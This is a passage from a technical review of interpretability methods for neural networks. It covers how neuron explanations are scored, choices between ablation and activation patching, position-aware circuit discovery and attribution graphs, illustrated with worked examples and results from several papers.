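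Choi and colleagues put the same 30-token chat prefix before every text, so their data can't show how a neuron responds to an ordinary word in the first position. This matters little for a chat model that always receives the prefix, but the descriptions may fail if someone runs the model without it. At first, their activation predictor couldn't score descriptions that mentioned special markers, such as the one at the start of a text. They solved this by adding new tokens to represent those markers in the predictor's input.

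They also acknowledge that top excerpts can miss a neuron's weaker activations, some of which affect the behaviour that researchers want to explain. Sampling excerpts from several activation levels would help, and they planned to do this in later work.

Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, recomputed the activations of sparse autoencoder features for GPT-2 small on excerpts stored by Neuronpedia, a public database of features. The median correlation with the stored activations was 0.978 when the excerpts began with the start-of-text marker, but only 0.082 when they didn't. Without the marker, the first ordinary token became the outlier and typically received 84% of a feature's total activation. A researcher who ranked excerpts processed without the marker by maximum activation could end up describing whatever words came first.

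### Causes in earlier tokens

A highlighted token shows where a neuron is active, but the cause may be elsewhere in the text. The neuron in the earlier transformer example activates at "the" when the previous token is a comma. An explainer that reads only the highlighted token might describe it as a neuron for "the" and miss that it depends on the comma.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, call this problem locality bias. To find the causes, they estimate how much each input token contributes to the activation:

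$$\text{attribution}_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial a}{\partial x_i}$$

where $x_i$ is the vector for input token $i$ and $a$ is the neuron's activation at the token being explained. The derivative measures how much the activation would change if that vector changed slightly. In the comma example, if we use 1 to represent each word's presence, the comma's signal has a weight of 2 and that of "the" has a weight of 0. Their attributions are 1 × 2 = 2 and 1 × 0 = 0, which identifies the comma as the cause.

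Researchers selected 128 neurons at random from each layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and found the 20 excerpts with the strongest activations of each sign. The eight preceding tokens accounted well for a neuron's activation only in the first three layers. In later layers, more of the cause lay further back. Neuronpedia's stored excerpts for GPT-2 small are 17 tokens long and usually centred on the peak activation, with eight tokens before it. The study and these excerpts involve different models and units, but together they suggest that such short excerpts often omit part of the cause.

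ADAG addresses this by highlighting the tokens with high attributions instead of those where the neuron is active. A language model then describes them in the usual way. Arora and colleagues tested this on eight groups of neurons involved in naming the capital of the state that contains Dallas. ADAG's descriptions of the causes scored 0.774 on average, about the same as a human expert's 0.779. For descriptions of the groups' effects on the next token, ADAG averaged 0.812 and the expert 0.648.

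These scores measure how well a description predicts attributions, so they aren't comparable with scores for predicting activations. ADAG leaves out attributions to the start-of-text marker. This keeps the marker from dominating the results, but the method can't show when a neuron depends on the marker.

### Scores that don't depend on the explanation

Computing one correlation over all tokens mixes the task of identifying the right excerpts with that of identifying the right tokens within them. Suppose a neuron's activations are 8, 0, 0 and 0 in one excerpt and all zero in another. A prediction of 1 for every token in the first excerpt and 0 for every token in the second has a correlation of about 0.38 with the true activations, although it doesn't identify which token is active. If the first excerpt's activations were 3, 3, 3 and 3, the same prediction would have a correlation of 1.

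Chen gives a formula for the highest score that such a prediction can reach:

$$\eta = \sqrt{\frac{V_\text{between}}{V_\text{total}}}$$

Here $V_\text{total}$ is the variance of the activations over all tokens, and $V_\text{between}$ is the variance after replacing every activation with its excerpt's average. In the example with one active token, the averages are 2 and 0, so $V_\text{between} = 1$. Since $V_\text{total} = 7$, $\eta = \sqrt{1/7} \approx 0.38$.

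Across 400 neurons from the 2023 study, the average $\eta$ was 0.288, well above GPT-4's average score of 0.160. OpenAI's data also list the five top-activating excerpts first. A method that predicted activity throughout those five scored 0.227 without using the explanation or the text. GPT-4 did not see this order, so we can't conclude that it took this shortcut, but the result does show that a modest score is weak evidence for an explanation.

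Fuzzing, a newer test, has a similar shortcut. A language model sees an excerpt with some tokens marked and judges whether those tokens fit a feature's description. Chen examined 1,001 stored tests of 500 features, almost all from early 2025. The score was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of active examples accepted and the share of inactive examples rejected. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 0.864 and Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.812.

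In these tests, 91.3% of the active examples peaked at the centre, the ninth of 17 tokens. A rule that accepted an example whenever the ninth token was marked scored 0.979. Neuronpedia had not stored the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from its code. When he instead assumed random marks on the inactive examples, the rule scored 0.880, still above the models' combined average of 0.838.

The language models showed little sign of using this rule. In the few examples where the peak was off centre, they usually still accepted the correct tokens. Chen also had Jev, a commercial model, predict activations for 49 features on the stored excerpts and on 64-token excerpts cut at random points around the activations. Its average score fell from 0.478 to 0.331, but the ranking of the features stayed similar, with a correlation of 0.732. The two sets of excerpts also differed in length and in their mix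 of active and inactive text, so the centred peaks may not account for the whole drop.

On the randomly cut excerpts, Jev scored only 0.013 when Chen gave it explanations of other features. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.194 with the right explanations and 0.019 with the wrong ones. Both models therefore gained information from the explanations. Chen recommends cutting excerpts at random points, keeping the start-of-text marker, and reporting the best score a rule can reach without the explanation.

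## Intervening on one copy or on all of them

Researchers change a neuron's activation to find out what the neuron contributes to the network's output, which a description of what activates it doesn't show. The most common change is ablation, which replaces the activation with zero or an average. When a neuron has many copies, "we ablated the neuron" can refer to several different experiments.

### Six ways to ablate one neuron

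Suppose a neuron's activations at the four tokens of a text are 6, 0, 2 and 0. Over a large set of texts, its average activation is 5 at the first token and 1 at each of the other three, so its overall average is 2. Each unit of activation at the first token adds 1 to the correct answer's score, each unit at the third adds 2, and activation at the other two adds nothing. The neuron therefore contributes 6 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 10 to the score.

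| Copies ablated | Replacement | New activations | New contribution | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Zero | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 10 |
| All | Overall average | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 6 | 4 |
| All | Average for each position | 5, 1, 1, 1 | 7 | 3 |
| Third only | Zero | 6, 0, 0, 0 | 6 | 4 |
| Third only | Overall average | 6, 0, 2, 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Third only | Average for that position | 6, 0, 1, 0 | 8 | 2 |

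The measured importance of this neuron ranges from 0 to 10, although nothing about the network or the text has changed.

Zero is a reasonable replacement for a neuron that is usually off. If the neuron is nearly always active, later layers may rarely have received a zero from it in training, so some of the damage may come from the unusual value itself. The overall average has a similar problem when one position's typical activation differs from the others. In the example, the average gives the first copy an activation of 2, when 5 is typical there.

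A per-position average removes only what is specific to the text being studied, so it suits a study of how a model handles a particular sentence. It would miss a function that the neuron performs at the first token of every text. It also requires positions to have the same meaning across texts, and they often don't.

The effects of ablating single copies don't always add up to the effect of ablating them all. They do in the example, where zeroing the first copy lowers the result by 6, zeroing the third lowers it by 4 and zeroing all of them lowers it by 10. But suppose a later layer uses only the neuron's largest activation, and two copies each have an activation of 4. Zeroing either one changes nothing, while zeroing both lowers the result from 4 to 0. Someone who tested the copies one at a time would wrongly conclude that the neuron doesn't matter.

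### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces an activation with its value from a run on another input. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure as three runs of the model. The first uses the original text, and the second uses a version without the information under study. In the third, the researcher swaps one part's activation between the two runs and continues the computation.

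For example, "The athlete that the managers" should continue with "like", and "The athlete that the manager" should continue with "likes". To patch one copy of a neuron, a researcher could run the plural sentence and replace the neuron's activation at the fifth token with its activation from the singular sentence. To patch all copies, the researcher would replace its activations at every token. In a model with causal masking, both experiments would give the same result, because the first four tokens are identical in the two sentences and so are the neuron's activations at those tokens. The results can differ when the changed word comes earlier in the sentence.

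The result also depends on the direction of the swap. Noising puts an activation from the altered text into the original run, to test whether the part is necessary. Denoising puts an activation from the original text into the altered run, to test whether the part is sufficient. In the example with two copies at 4, suppose both would be 0 on the altered text. Noising one copy has no effect, so neither copy is necessary, but denoising one copy restores the full result of 4, so each copy is sufficient.

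The replacement value can also affect which circuit a researcher finds. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite earlier work in which patching results changed depending on whether the replacement was zero, an average or another input's activation.

### Removing a snow detector from every position

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), Bau, Zhu and colleagues ablated shared units in VGG-16, a convolutional network trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene. Its last convolutional layer has 512 channels with 14 × 14 positions, so each unit has 196 copies and the layer has 100,352 copies in total. To ablate a unit, they set all 196 of its activations to zero without retraining the rest of the network.

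A balanced test, on which guessing scores 50%, measured how well the network could still tell one kind of scene from all the others after units were removed. Removing a single unit that detected snow lowered accuracy on ski resorts by 9–10%, according to Feucht and Bau. The four units whose removal lowered accuracy the most detected snow, mountains, houses and trees.

| Units removed from the last convolutional layer | Accuracy on ski resorts | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
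|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | not given |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The 20 units were thus nearly necessary and nearly sufficient for recognising ski resorts. Other classes gave similar results. When the researchers removed the 20 most important units for each class in turn, accuracy on that class averaged 53.0%. They ranked the units on training photographs and measured accuracy on others, which guards against picking units that only seemed important by chance.

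This experiment shows that the network uses its shared snow detector to recognise ski resorts, but not whether snow matters more at the bottom of the picture than at the top. After this layer, VGG-16 keeps only the largest activation in each 2 × 2 block of copies and passes the results to a fully connected layer. Each of the 49 blocks has its own outgoing weights, so snow could well matter more in some parts of the picture than in others. Testing every copy separately would take 196 ablations for the snow unit alone.

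### Drawing a door in one place

In an image generator, researchers can see where a change takes effect. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *GAN Dissection*, studied generative adversarial networks (GANs), which turn a list of random numbers into a realistic picture. Their notation separates the choice of units from the choice of positions. If $r$ holds a layer's activations, $U$ is a set of channels and $P$ a set of positions, then

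$$r_{U,P} = 0 \quad\text{(ablation)} \qquad\text{and}\qquad r_{U,P} = k \quad\text{(insertion)}$$

where $k$ is a fixed high value for each unit. $P$ can be the whole feature map or a single position. A paper that reports both $U$ and $P$ leaves no doubt about which copies it changed.

With $P$ set to the whole map, Bau and colleagues could remove one kind of object from the picture. In their later work on a generator of church scenes, they zeroed the 20 of the layer's 512 units that best matched trees. Over 10,000 images, the area covered by trees fell by 53.3%. Walls and windows appeared where the trees had been, so the generator had apparently computed details of the building that the original picture didn't show. In conference rooms, ablating 20 units erased most of the people, curtains and windows, but tables and chairs were harder to remove and only became smaller or fewer.

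Ablating units at every position also suits repairing a defect that can appear anywhere in an image. In one generator, Bau and colleagues switched off 20 units that were active on visible flaws. A standard measure of the distance between generated and real images fell from 43.16 to 27.14. Switching off 20 random units instead gave 43.17.

Bau and colleagues inserted a door by setting 20 units associated with doors to a high value at one position. In the church generator, this layer has an 8 × 8 grid, so the edit changed 20 of the units' 1,280 copies. The new door's size, style and angle suited the building around it. They later repeated the insertion at every position in 10,000 images. Doors appeared readily on buildings, especially where there was already a window, but almost never in trees or in the sky.

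The units and activations were the same in each case, and the outgoing weights don't depend on position except near the border, so the difference must come from the surrounding activations and from how later layers combine them with the inserted ones. The researchers could not explain how those layers suppressed a door in the sky. The units draw doors only in suitable surroundings, which an experiment on whole feature maps could easily have missed.

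Averaging over positions can hide the same fact. To compare sets of units, the 2018 work measures the average causal effect

$$\delta = \mathbb{E}[s(x_\text{inserted})] - \mathbb{E}[s(x_\text{ablated})]$$

where $s$ indicates whether a given part of the image shows the object, and the average runs over images and positions. If ablation leaves no doors and insertion produces one at every tested place on a building but nowhere else, and buildings make up a tenth of the places, $\delta$ is 0.1. It would also be 0.1 if insertion worked a tenth of the time everywhere.

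### When effects at different tokens cancel

A circuit is a network of linked nodes, and each node can be either a shared unit or one of its copies. If nodes are shared units, a circuit must include a neuron at every token or at none, whereas if they are copies, it can include the neuron at the third token but not the fourth.

Suppose ablating one copy at a time changes the score of the correct answer as follows. Positive numbers mean that the copy was helping.

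| Unit | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Sum | Sum of sizes | Largest size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +9 | −8 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 17 | 9 |
| B | 0 | +4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| C | +2 | +2 | +2 | +2 | 8 | 8 | 2 |

A is the least important unit by the plain sum, because its two large effects nearly cancel, but the most important by the sum of sizes, which ignores the signs. C ranks above B on both sums, although each copy of C has half the effect of B's one active copy. If we treat each copy as a separate node, the three most important nodes are A at tokens 1 and 2 and B at token 2, with no copy of C among them.

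If effects add up, the plain sum correctly predicts that ablating all copies of A will lower the score by 1. A researcher would be wrong to conclude from this small total that A does little. The sum of sizes avoids this error, but it doesn't predict the result of any single ablation.

### Searching for circuits one token at a time

In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) examined how much this matters in real models. Researchers who traced circuits by hand often kept track of token positions, but later automatic methods usually combined them. Haklay and colleagues studied links between larger parts of a model, such as attention heads, rather than between single neurons. These parts also have a copy at every token, so the same problem arises.

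Their starting point was edge attribution patching, which estimates the effect of patching a link without running the model again for each one. For a link from part $u$ to part $v$, the estimate is

$$g = (z_u^* - z_u)^\top \nabla_v M$$

Here $z_u$ is the output of $u$ on the original text, $z_u^*$ is its output on the altered text, and $M$ is the score under study. The gradient $\nabla_v M$ is the rate at which $M$ changes with the input to $v$. If the output is a single number that falls from 3 to 1 and the gradient is 0.5, the estimated effect is −2 × 0.5 = −1.

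They tested for cancellation in GPT-2 small with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should end with "Mary". The score was the model's preference for "Mary" over "John". They ranked the links once by adding up the sizes of the effects over all tokens and sentences, so nothing could cancel. For a second ranking, they added the signed effects over the tokens of each sentence, then took the size of the total. They also tested for the problem with unit C, by comparing the sum of sizes with a ranking that used only each link's largest effect in a sentence.

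| Links compared | Difference when signs can cancel | Control | Difference between sum and largest effect | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 17.1% | 3.9% | 17.5% | 3.6% |
| Top 5% | 13.4% | 2.4% | 14.6% | 2.1% |
| Top 10% | 12.1% | 2.3% | 12.4% | 2.2% |

The first figure means that 17.1% of the links in the top 1% of one ranking were missing from the top 1% of the other. The controls measure how much a ranking changed when the researchers used the same method on a different sample of sentences. Combining tokens therefore changed the list about four times as much as resampling did, though more than 80% of the top links stayed the same.

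Their own method, position-aware edge attribution patching (PEAP), scores each link at each token separately. The original formula holds only when both linked parts are at the same token, so PEAP adds a way to score links between tokens, which run through attention heads. It replaces a single query, key or value with its version from the altered text, recalculates the head's output, and multiplies the change by the gradient for that output. The scores then show which tokens a head draws on as well as whether the head matters.

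The researchers first compared the methods on sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", where the next two digits should be above 41. They used 500 sentences to find the circuits and another 500 to test them, and measured how often a circuit's top answer matched the full model's. PEAP's circuits matched about as often with orders of magnitude fewer links. Some of this reduction is expected, because a circuit that ignores position has to keep a link at every token if it needs the link at one. But the smaller circuit is also a more specific claim about the model.

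### Lining up texts of different lengths

Every sentence in that first comparison has the same number of tokens, with the same kind of word at each position. Most text datasets are less regular. If one sentence begins "The war" and another "The Black Plague", the third token is a verb in the first and part of the subject in the second, so averaging the effects at token 3 would mix the two.

Haklay and colleagues solve this with schemas, which divide every text into the same ordered list of labelled spans. "War" and "Black Plague" would both belong to a span called "Subject". The score of a link in the schema is the sum of its scores over the tokens in the span, averaged over all texts:

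$$g_S(e) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\;\sum_{e' \in f_x(e)} g_x(e')$$

where $D$ is the set of texts and $f_x(e)$ contains the links in text $x$ that correspond to link $e$ in the schema. If a link scores 2 at "war" in one text, and 3 at "Black" and 1 at "Plague" in the other, its score for "Subject" is (2 + 4)/2 = 3. If the final circuit includes the link at "Subject", it includes it at every token of that span. A schema therefore sits between the two definitions of a node: it merges copies within a span and keeps those in different spans apart.

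Writing schemas by hand takes time and some knowledge of the task. The researchers had a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, propose three schemas from different samples of the data, merge them into one, and apply the merged schema to each text. They also tried giving Claude a mask marking the tokens that most influenced the studied model's answer. Claude put all four digits of the starting year into one span without the mask, but separated the first two from the last two when it had the mask, as the human-designed schema did. The resulting circuits were also more faithful at small sizes.

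The full comparison tested GPT-2 small on the year task and the "Mary and John" task, and Llama-3-8B on the "Mary and John" task. It also included a test of gender stereotypes about professions. In all of these tests, circuits that distinguished positions reached high agreement with the full model at much smaller sizes. Automatic schemas with the mask did about as well as human ones. They did slightly better for Llama-3-8B on the "Mary and John" task, perhaps because the human schema came from earlier work on GPT-2 small.

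Texts that share a schema must all contain the same spans in the same order, so "In 1453 the war began" couldn't share one with "The war began in 1453". There is also no agreed standard for a good schema. Because the formula adds signed scores, positive and negative effects can still cancel within a span or between texts.

### Circuits made of neuron copies

Arora and colleagues use the finer definition for their circuits of MLP neurons, with one node per copy. Their main test was a subject–verb agreement benchmark with four kinds of sentence, from simple ones such as "The parents" to ones with a distracting noun, such as "The secretaries near the cars". For each kind, they used 300 pairs of singular and plural sentences to find a circuit in Llama 3.1 8B and 40 new pairs to test it. The score $m$ was the model's preference for the correct verb form over the other.

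To test a circuit $C$, they replaced everything outside it with its average over the data. Since each node belongs to one token, this definition gives a per-position average. They then calculated

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $M$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every node ablated. If the three scores are 4.6 for the circuit, 5 for the full model and 1 with everything ablated, faithfulness is 3.6/4 = 0.9. For the second measure, completeness, they ablated the circuit and kept the rest. A score of 1.2 would then give 0.2/4 = 0.05. Despite the name, a good circuit has a completeness near 0, because little of the behaviour should survive without it.

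About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect results on both measures. The paper counts each copy of a neuron as a separate node, so the number of different shared units may be smaller. The model's 458,752 MLP neurons have 2,752,512 copies in a six-token sentence, so the circuit contains less than 0.01% of those copies.

Arora and colleagues argue that neurons looked like a poor choice in earlier comparisons partly because of where researchers measured them. Those studies used the coordinates of the MLP layer's output, which come after the outgoing weights have mixed the neurons together and aren't a privileged basis. Circuits made of activations from inside the layer were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of output coordinates.

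The remaining difference between neurons and sparse autoencoder features depended on how the researchers chose the nodes. Their first method, integrated gradients, moves an activation in steps from its value on one sentence to its value on the other and averages the gradient along the way. It needed ten backward passes through the model, and neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than feature circuits. Their alternative, RelP, holds the attention patterns, the normalization scale and part of each nonlinearity fixed at their values for the current text, then calculates the gradient in a single backward pass. With RelP, neurons did as well as the features.

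Both changes altered only the measurement, not the model. The comparison is therefore good evidence that a finding such as "neurons give large circuits" can come from the choice of coordinates and scoring method. However, the sentences are short and follow templates. The ranking held when the researchers found circuits without the paired sentences, but they still tested those circuits on the same four kinds of sentence.

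### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph maps how the parts of a model contribute to its answer on one prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) developed the method for features from cross-layer transcoders. These are auxiliary networks that reproduce the outputs of MLP layers using only a few active features at a time. Arora and colleagues built similar graphs from neurons. In both, each node is a feature or neuron at one token, and each link estimates how much one node directly contributes to another.

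Holding the attention patterns fixed makes it possible to separate the prompt's part in a link from the weights' part. Suppose neuron $s$ at token $i$ affects a later neuron $t$ at token $j$ through one attention head. Leaving out normalization, its contribution to the weighted sum of $t$ is

$$\text{link} = a_{s,i}\; A_{j,i}\; \left(w_t^\text{in} \cdot W_O W_V\, w_s^\text{out}\right)$$

The activation $a_{s,i}$ and the attention $A_{j,i}$ from token $j$ to token $i$ depend on the prompt. The expression in brackets contains only weights, so it is the same for every pair of copies of these two neurons in every prompt. If both neurons are at the same token, the direct link through the residual stream does not pass through an attention head, and the whole expression reduces to $a_{s,i}\,(w_t^\text{in} \cdot w_s^\text{out})$.

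For example, suppose the bracketed part is 0.5 and the activation is 4. If the attention is 0.5, the link is 1. In a second prompt, where the attention is 0.1, the link is 0.2. In a third, where the neuron is inactive, the link is 0. An attribution graph for the third prompt would show no link between the two neurons, though the weights that could connect them are still there.

The fixed parts alone do not give a single map of the model that holds for all prompts, because a large fixed connection between two neurons has no effect if they are never active in the same text. Ameisen and colleagues therefore also used statistics on which features are active together to judge which connections matter in practice.

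Even after a researcher drops the weak nodes, a graph for one prompt can be hard to understand. Ameisen and colleagues grouped related nodes by hand into "supernodes". A supernode can contain different features with a similar role, or copies of one feature at several tokens. Arora and colleagues grouped neurons in a similar way for a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found 257 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that each accounted for at least 0.5% of the combined score of the five most likely next tokens. They chose 23 with clear descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

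To test the groups, they multiplied each group's activations by a positive or negative factor. For five of the six groups, this changed the model's top answer in a way that fitted the group's label. Weakening the "Texas" group, for instance, made the model name the capital of another state. Intervening on the "state" group didn't change the top answer, so its label has less support. The published list gives each neuron's layer, number and sign but not its token, so a reader can't tell which copies matter.

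### What separate nodes cost

Treating each neuron's copies as separate nodes makes the search much larger. GPT-2 small has 36,864 MLP neurons, which form 622,854,144 pairs in different layers. In a 20-token text, each neuron has 20 copies, so there are 737,280 nodes. Under causal masking, a copy can affect copies only at its own token and at later ones, so each pair of neurons has 20 × 21/2 = 210 possible links, or about 131 billion in total. Researchers examine only some of these. When Arora and colleagues scored links for the agreement task, they first kept only the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, which still left up to 500,000 links per example. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

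A circuit of copies also describes only one prompt, or a set of prompts with matching positions. To find out whether a result generalises, researchers have to test the shared unit on other prompts. Arora and colleagues did this with the strongest neuron in the "say a capital" group, multiplying its activation by factors from 0 to 2 across 50 questions about state capitals. In most of the questions, changing this one neuron could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state. They had used the graph for a single question about Dallas to choose the neuron, and the wider experiment showed that its role wasn't limited to that question.

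Differences between circuits are weaker evidence of different mechanisms than they seem. Bayat Makou and colleagues gave five Pythia models a copying task, in which the sequence "A B C D … A B C" should continue with "D". They varied how common the tokens were in the models' training data, using four frequency bands and a mixed control, and searched for a circuit three times in each condition. The 75 circuits differed between bands, but also between repeated searches within the same band. Links found only in one band usually helped just as much in the others. In every model except the smallest, links found in most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

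Their main method made one decision about each link for all tokens, so it couldn't detect a link that worked at different tokens in different bands. To check for this, they scored every link separately at each token. The original and altered prompts differed only in the last five tokens, so the scores at the 17 earlier positions were exactly zero, as expected. When they added up the signed scores over tokens, 7–13% of the total size cancelled out. Between 64% and 74% of the total came from the final token, where the model makes its prediction.

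For links that two circuits shared, they used cosine similarity to compare how the scores were spread over the five tokens. The similarity was 0.981 to 0.995 for circuits from the same band and 0.978 to 0.990 for circuits from different bands. The gap was between 0.002 and 0.006 in each model. Based on a test that shuffled the band labels, the gap is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0011 for the smallest model and 0.0001 for the others), but it is very small.

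The 7–13% isn't directly comparable with the 17.1% that Haklay and colleagues found, because the first is a share of the total score and the second is the share of top links that change. The tasks also differ. In the copying task, most of the effect is at a single token, so there is less to cancel when tokens are combined. In a sentence with two names, one of them repeated, the effect is spread over more tokens, so combining them is likely to be riskier.

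Bayat Makou and colleagues don't take the gap as evidence that the bands use different computations. They based the gap on estimated scores without searching again for circuits with separate tokens, and they didn't test whether a circuit with token-specific links from one band works in the others. Such a test is needed because, when they compared whole links, most of the differences they found didn't affect what the circuits could do.

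The same paper found that lenient testing can hide a circuit's faults. Accuracy was up to 85 percentage points higher when the researchers kept every outgoing link of each included part than when they kept only the links the search had selected. Keeping all copies of a neuron when a circuit includes only one could inflate the circuit's score in a similar way, so testing a claim about one copy requires ablating the others.
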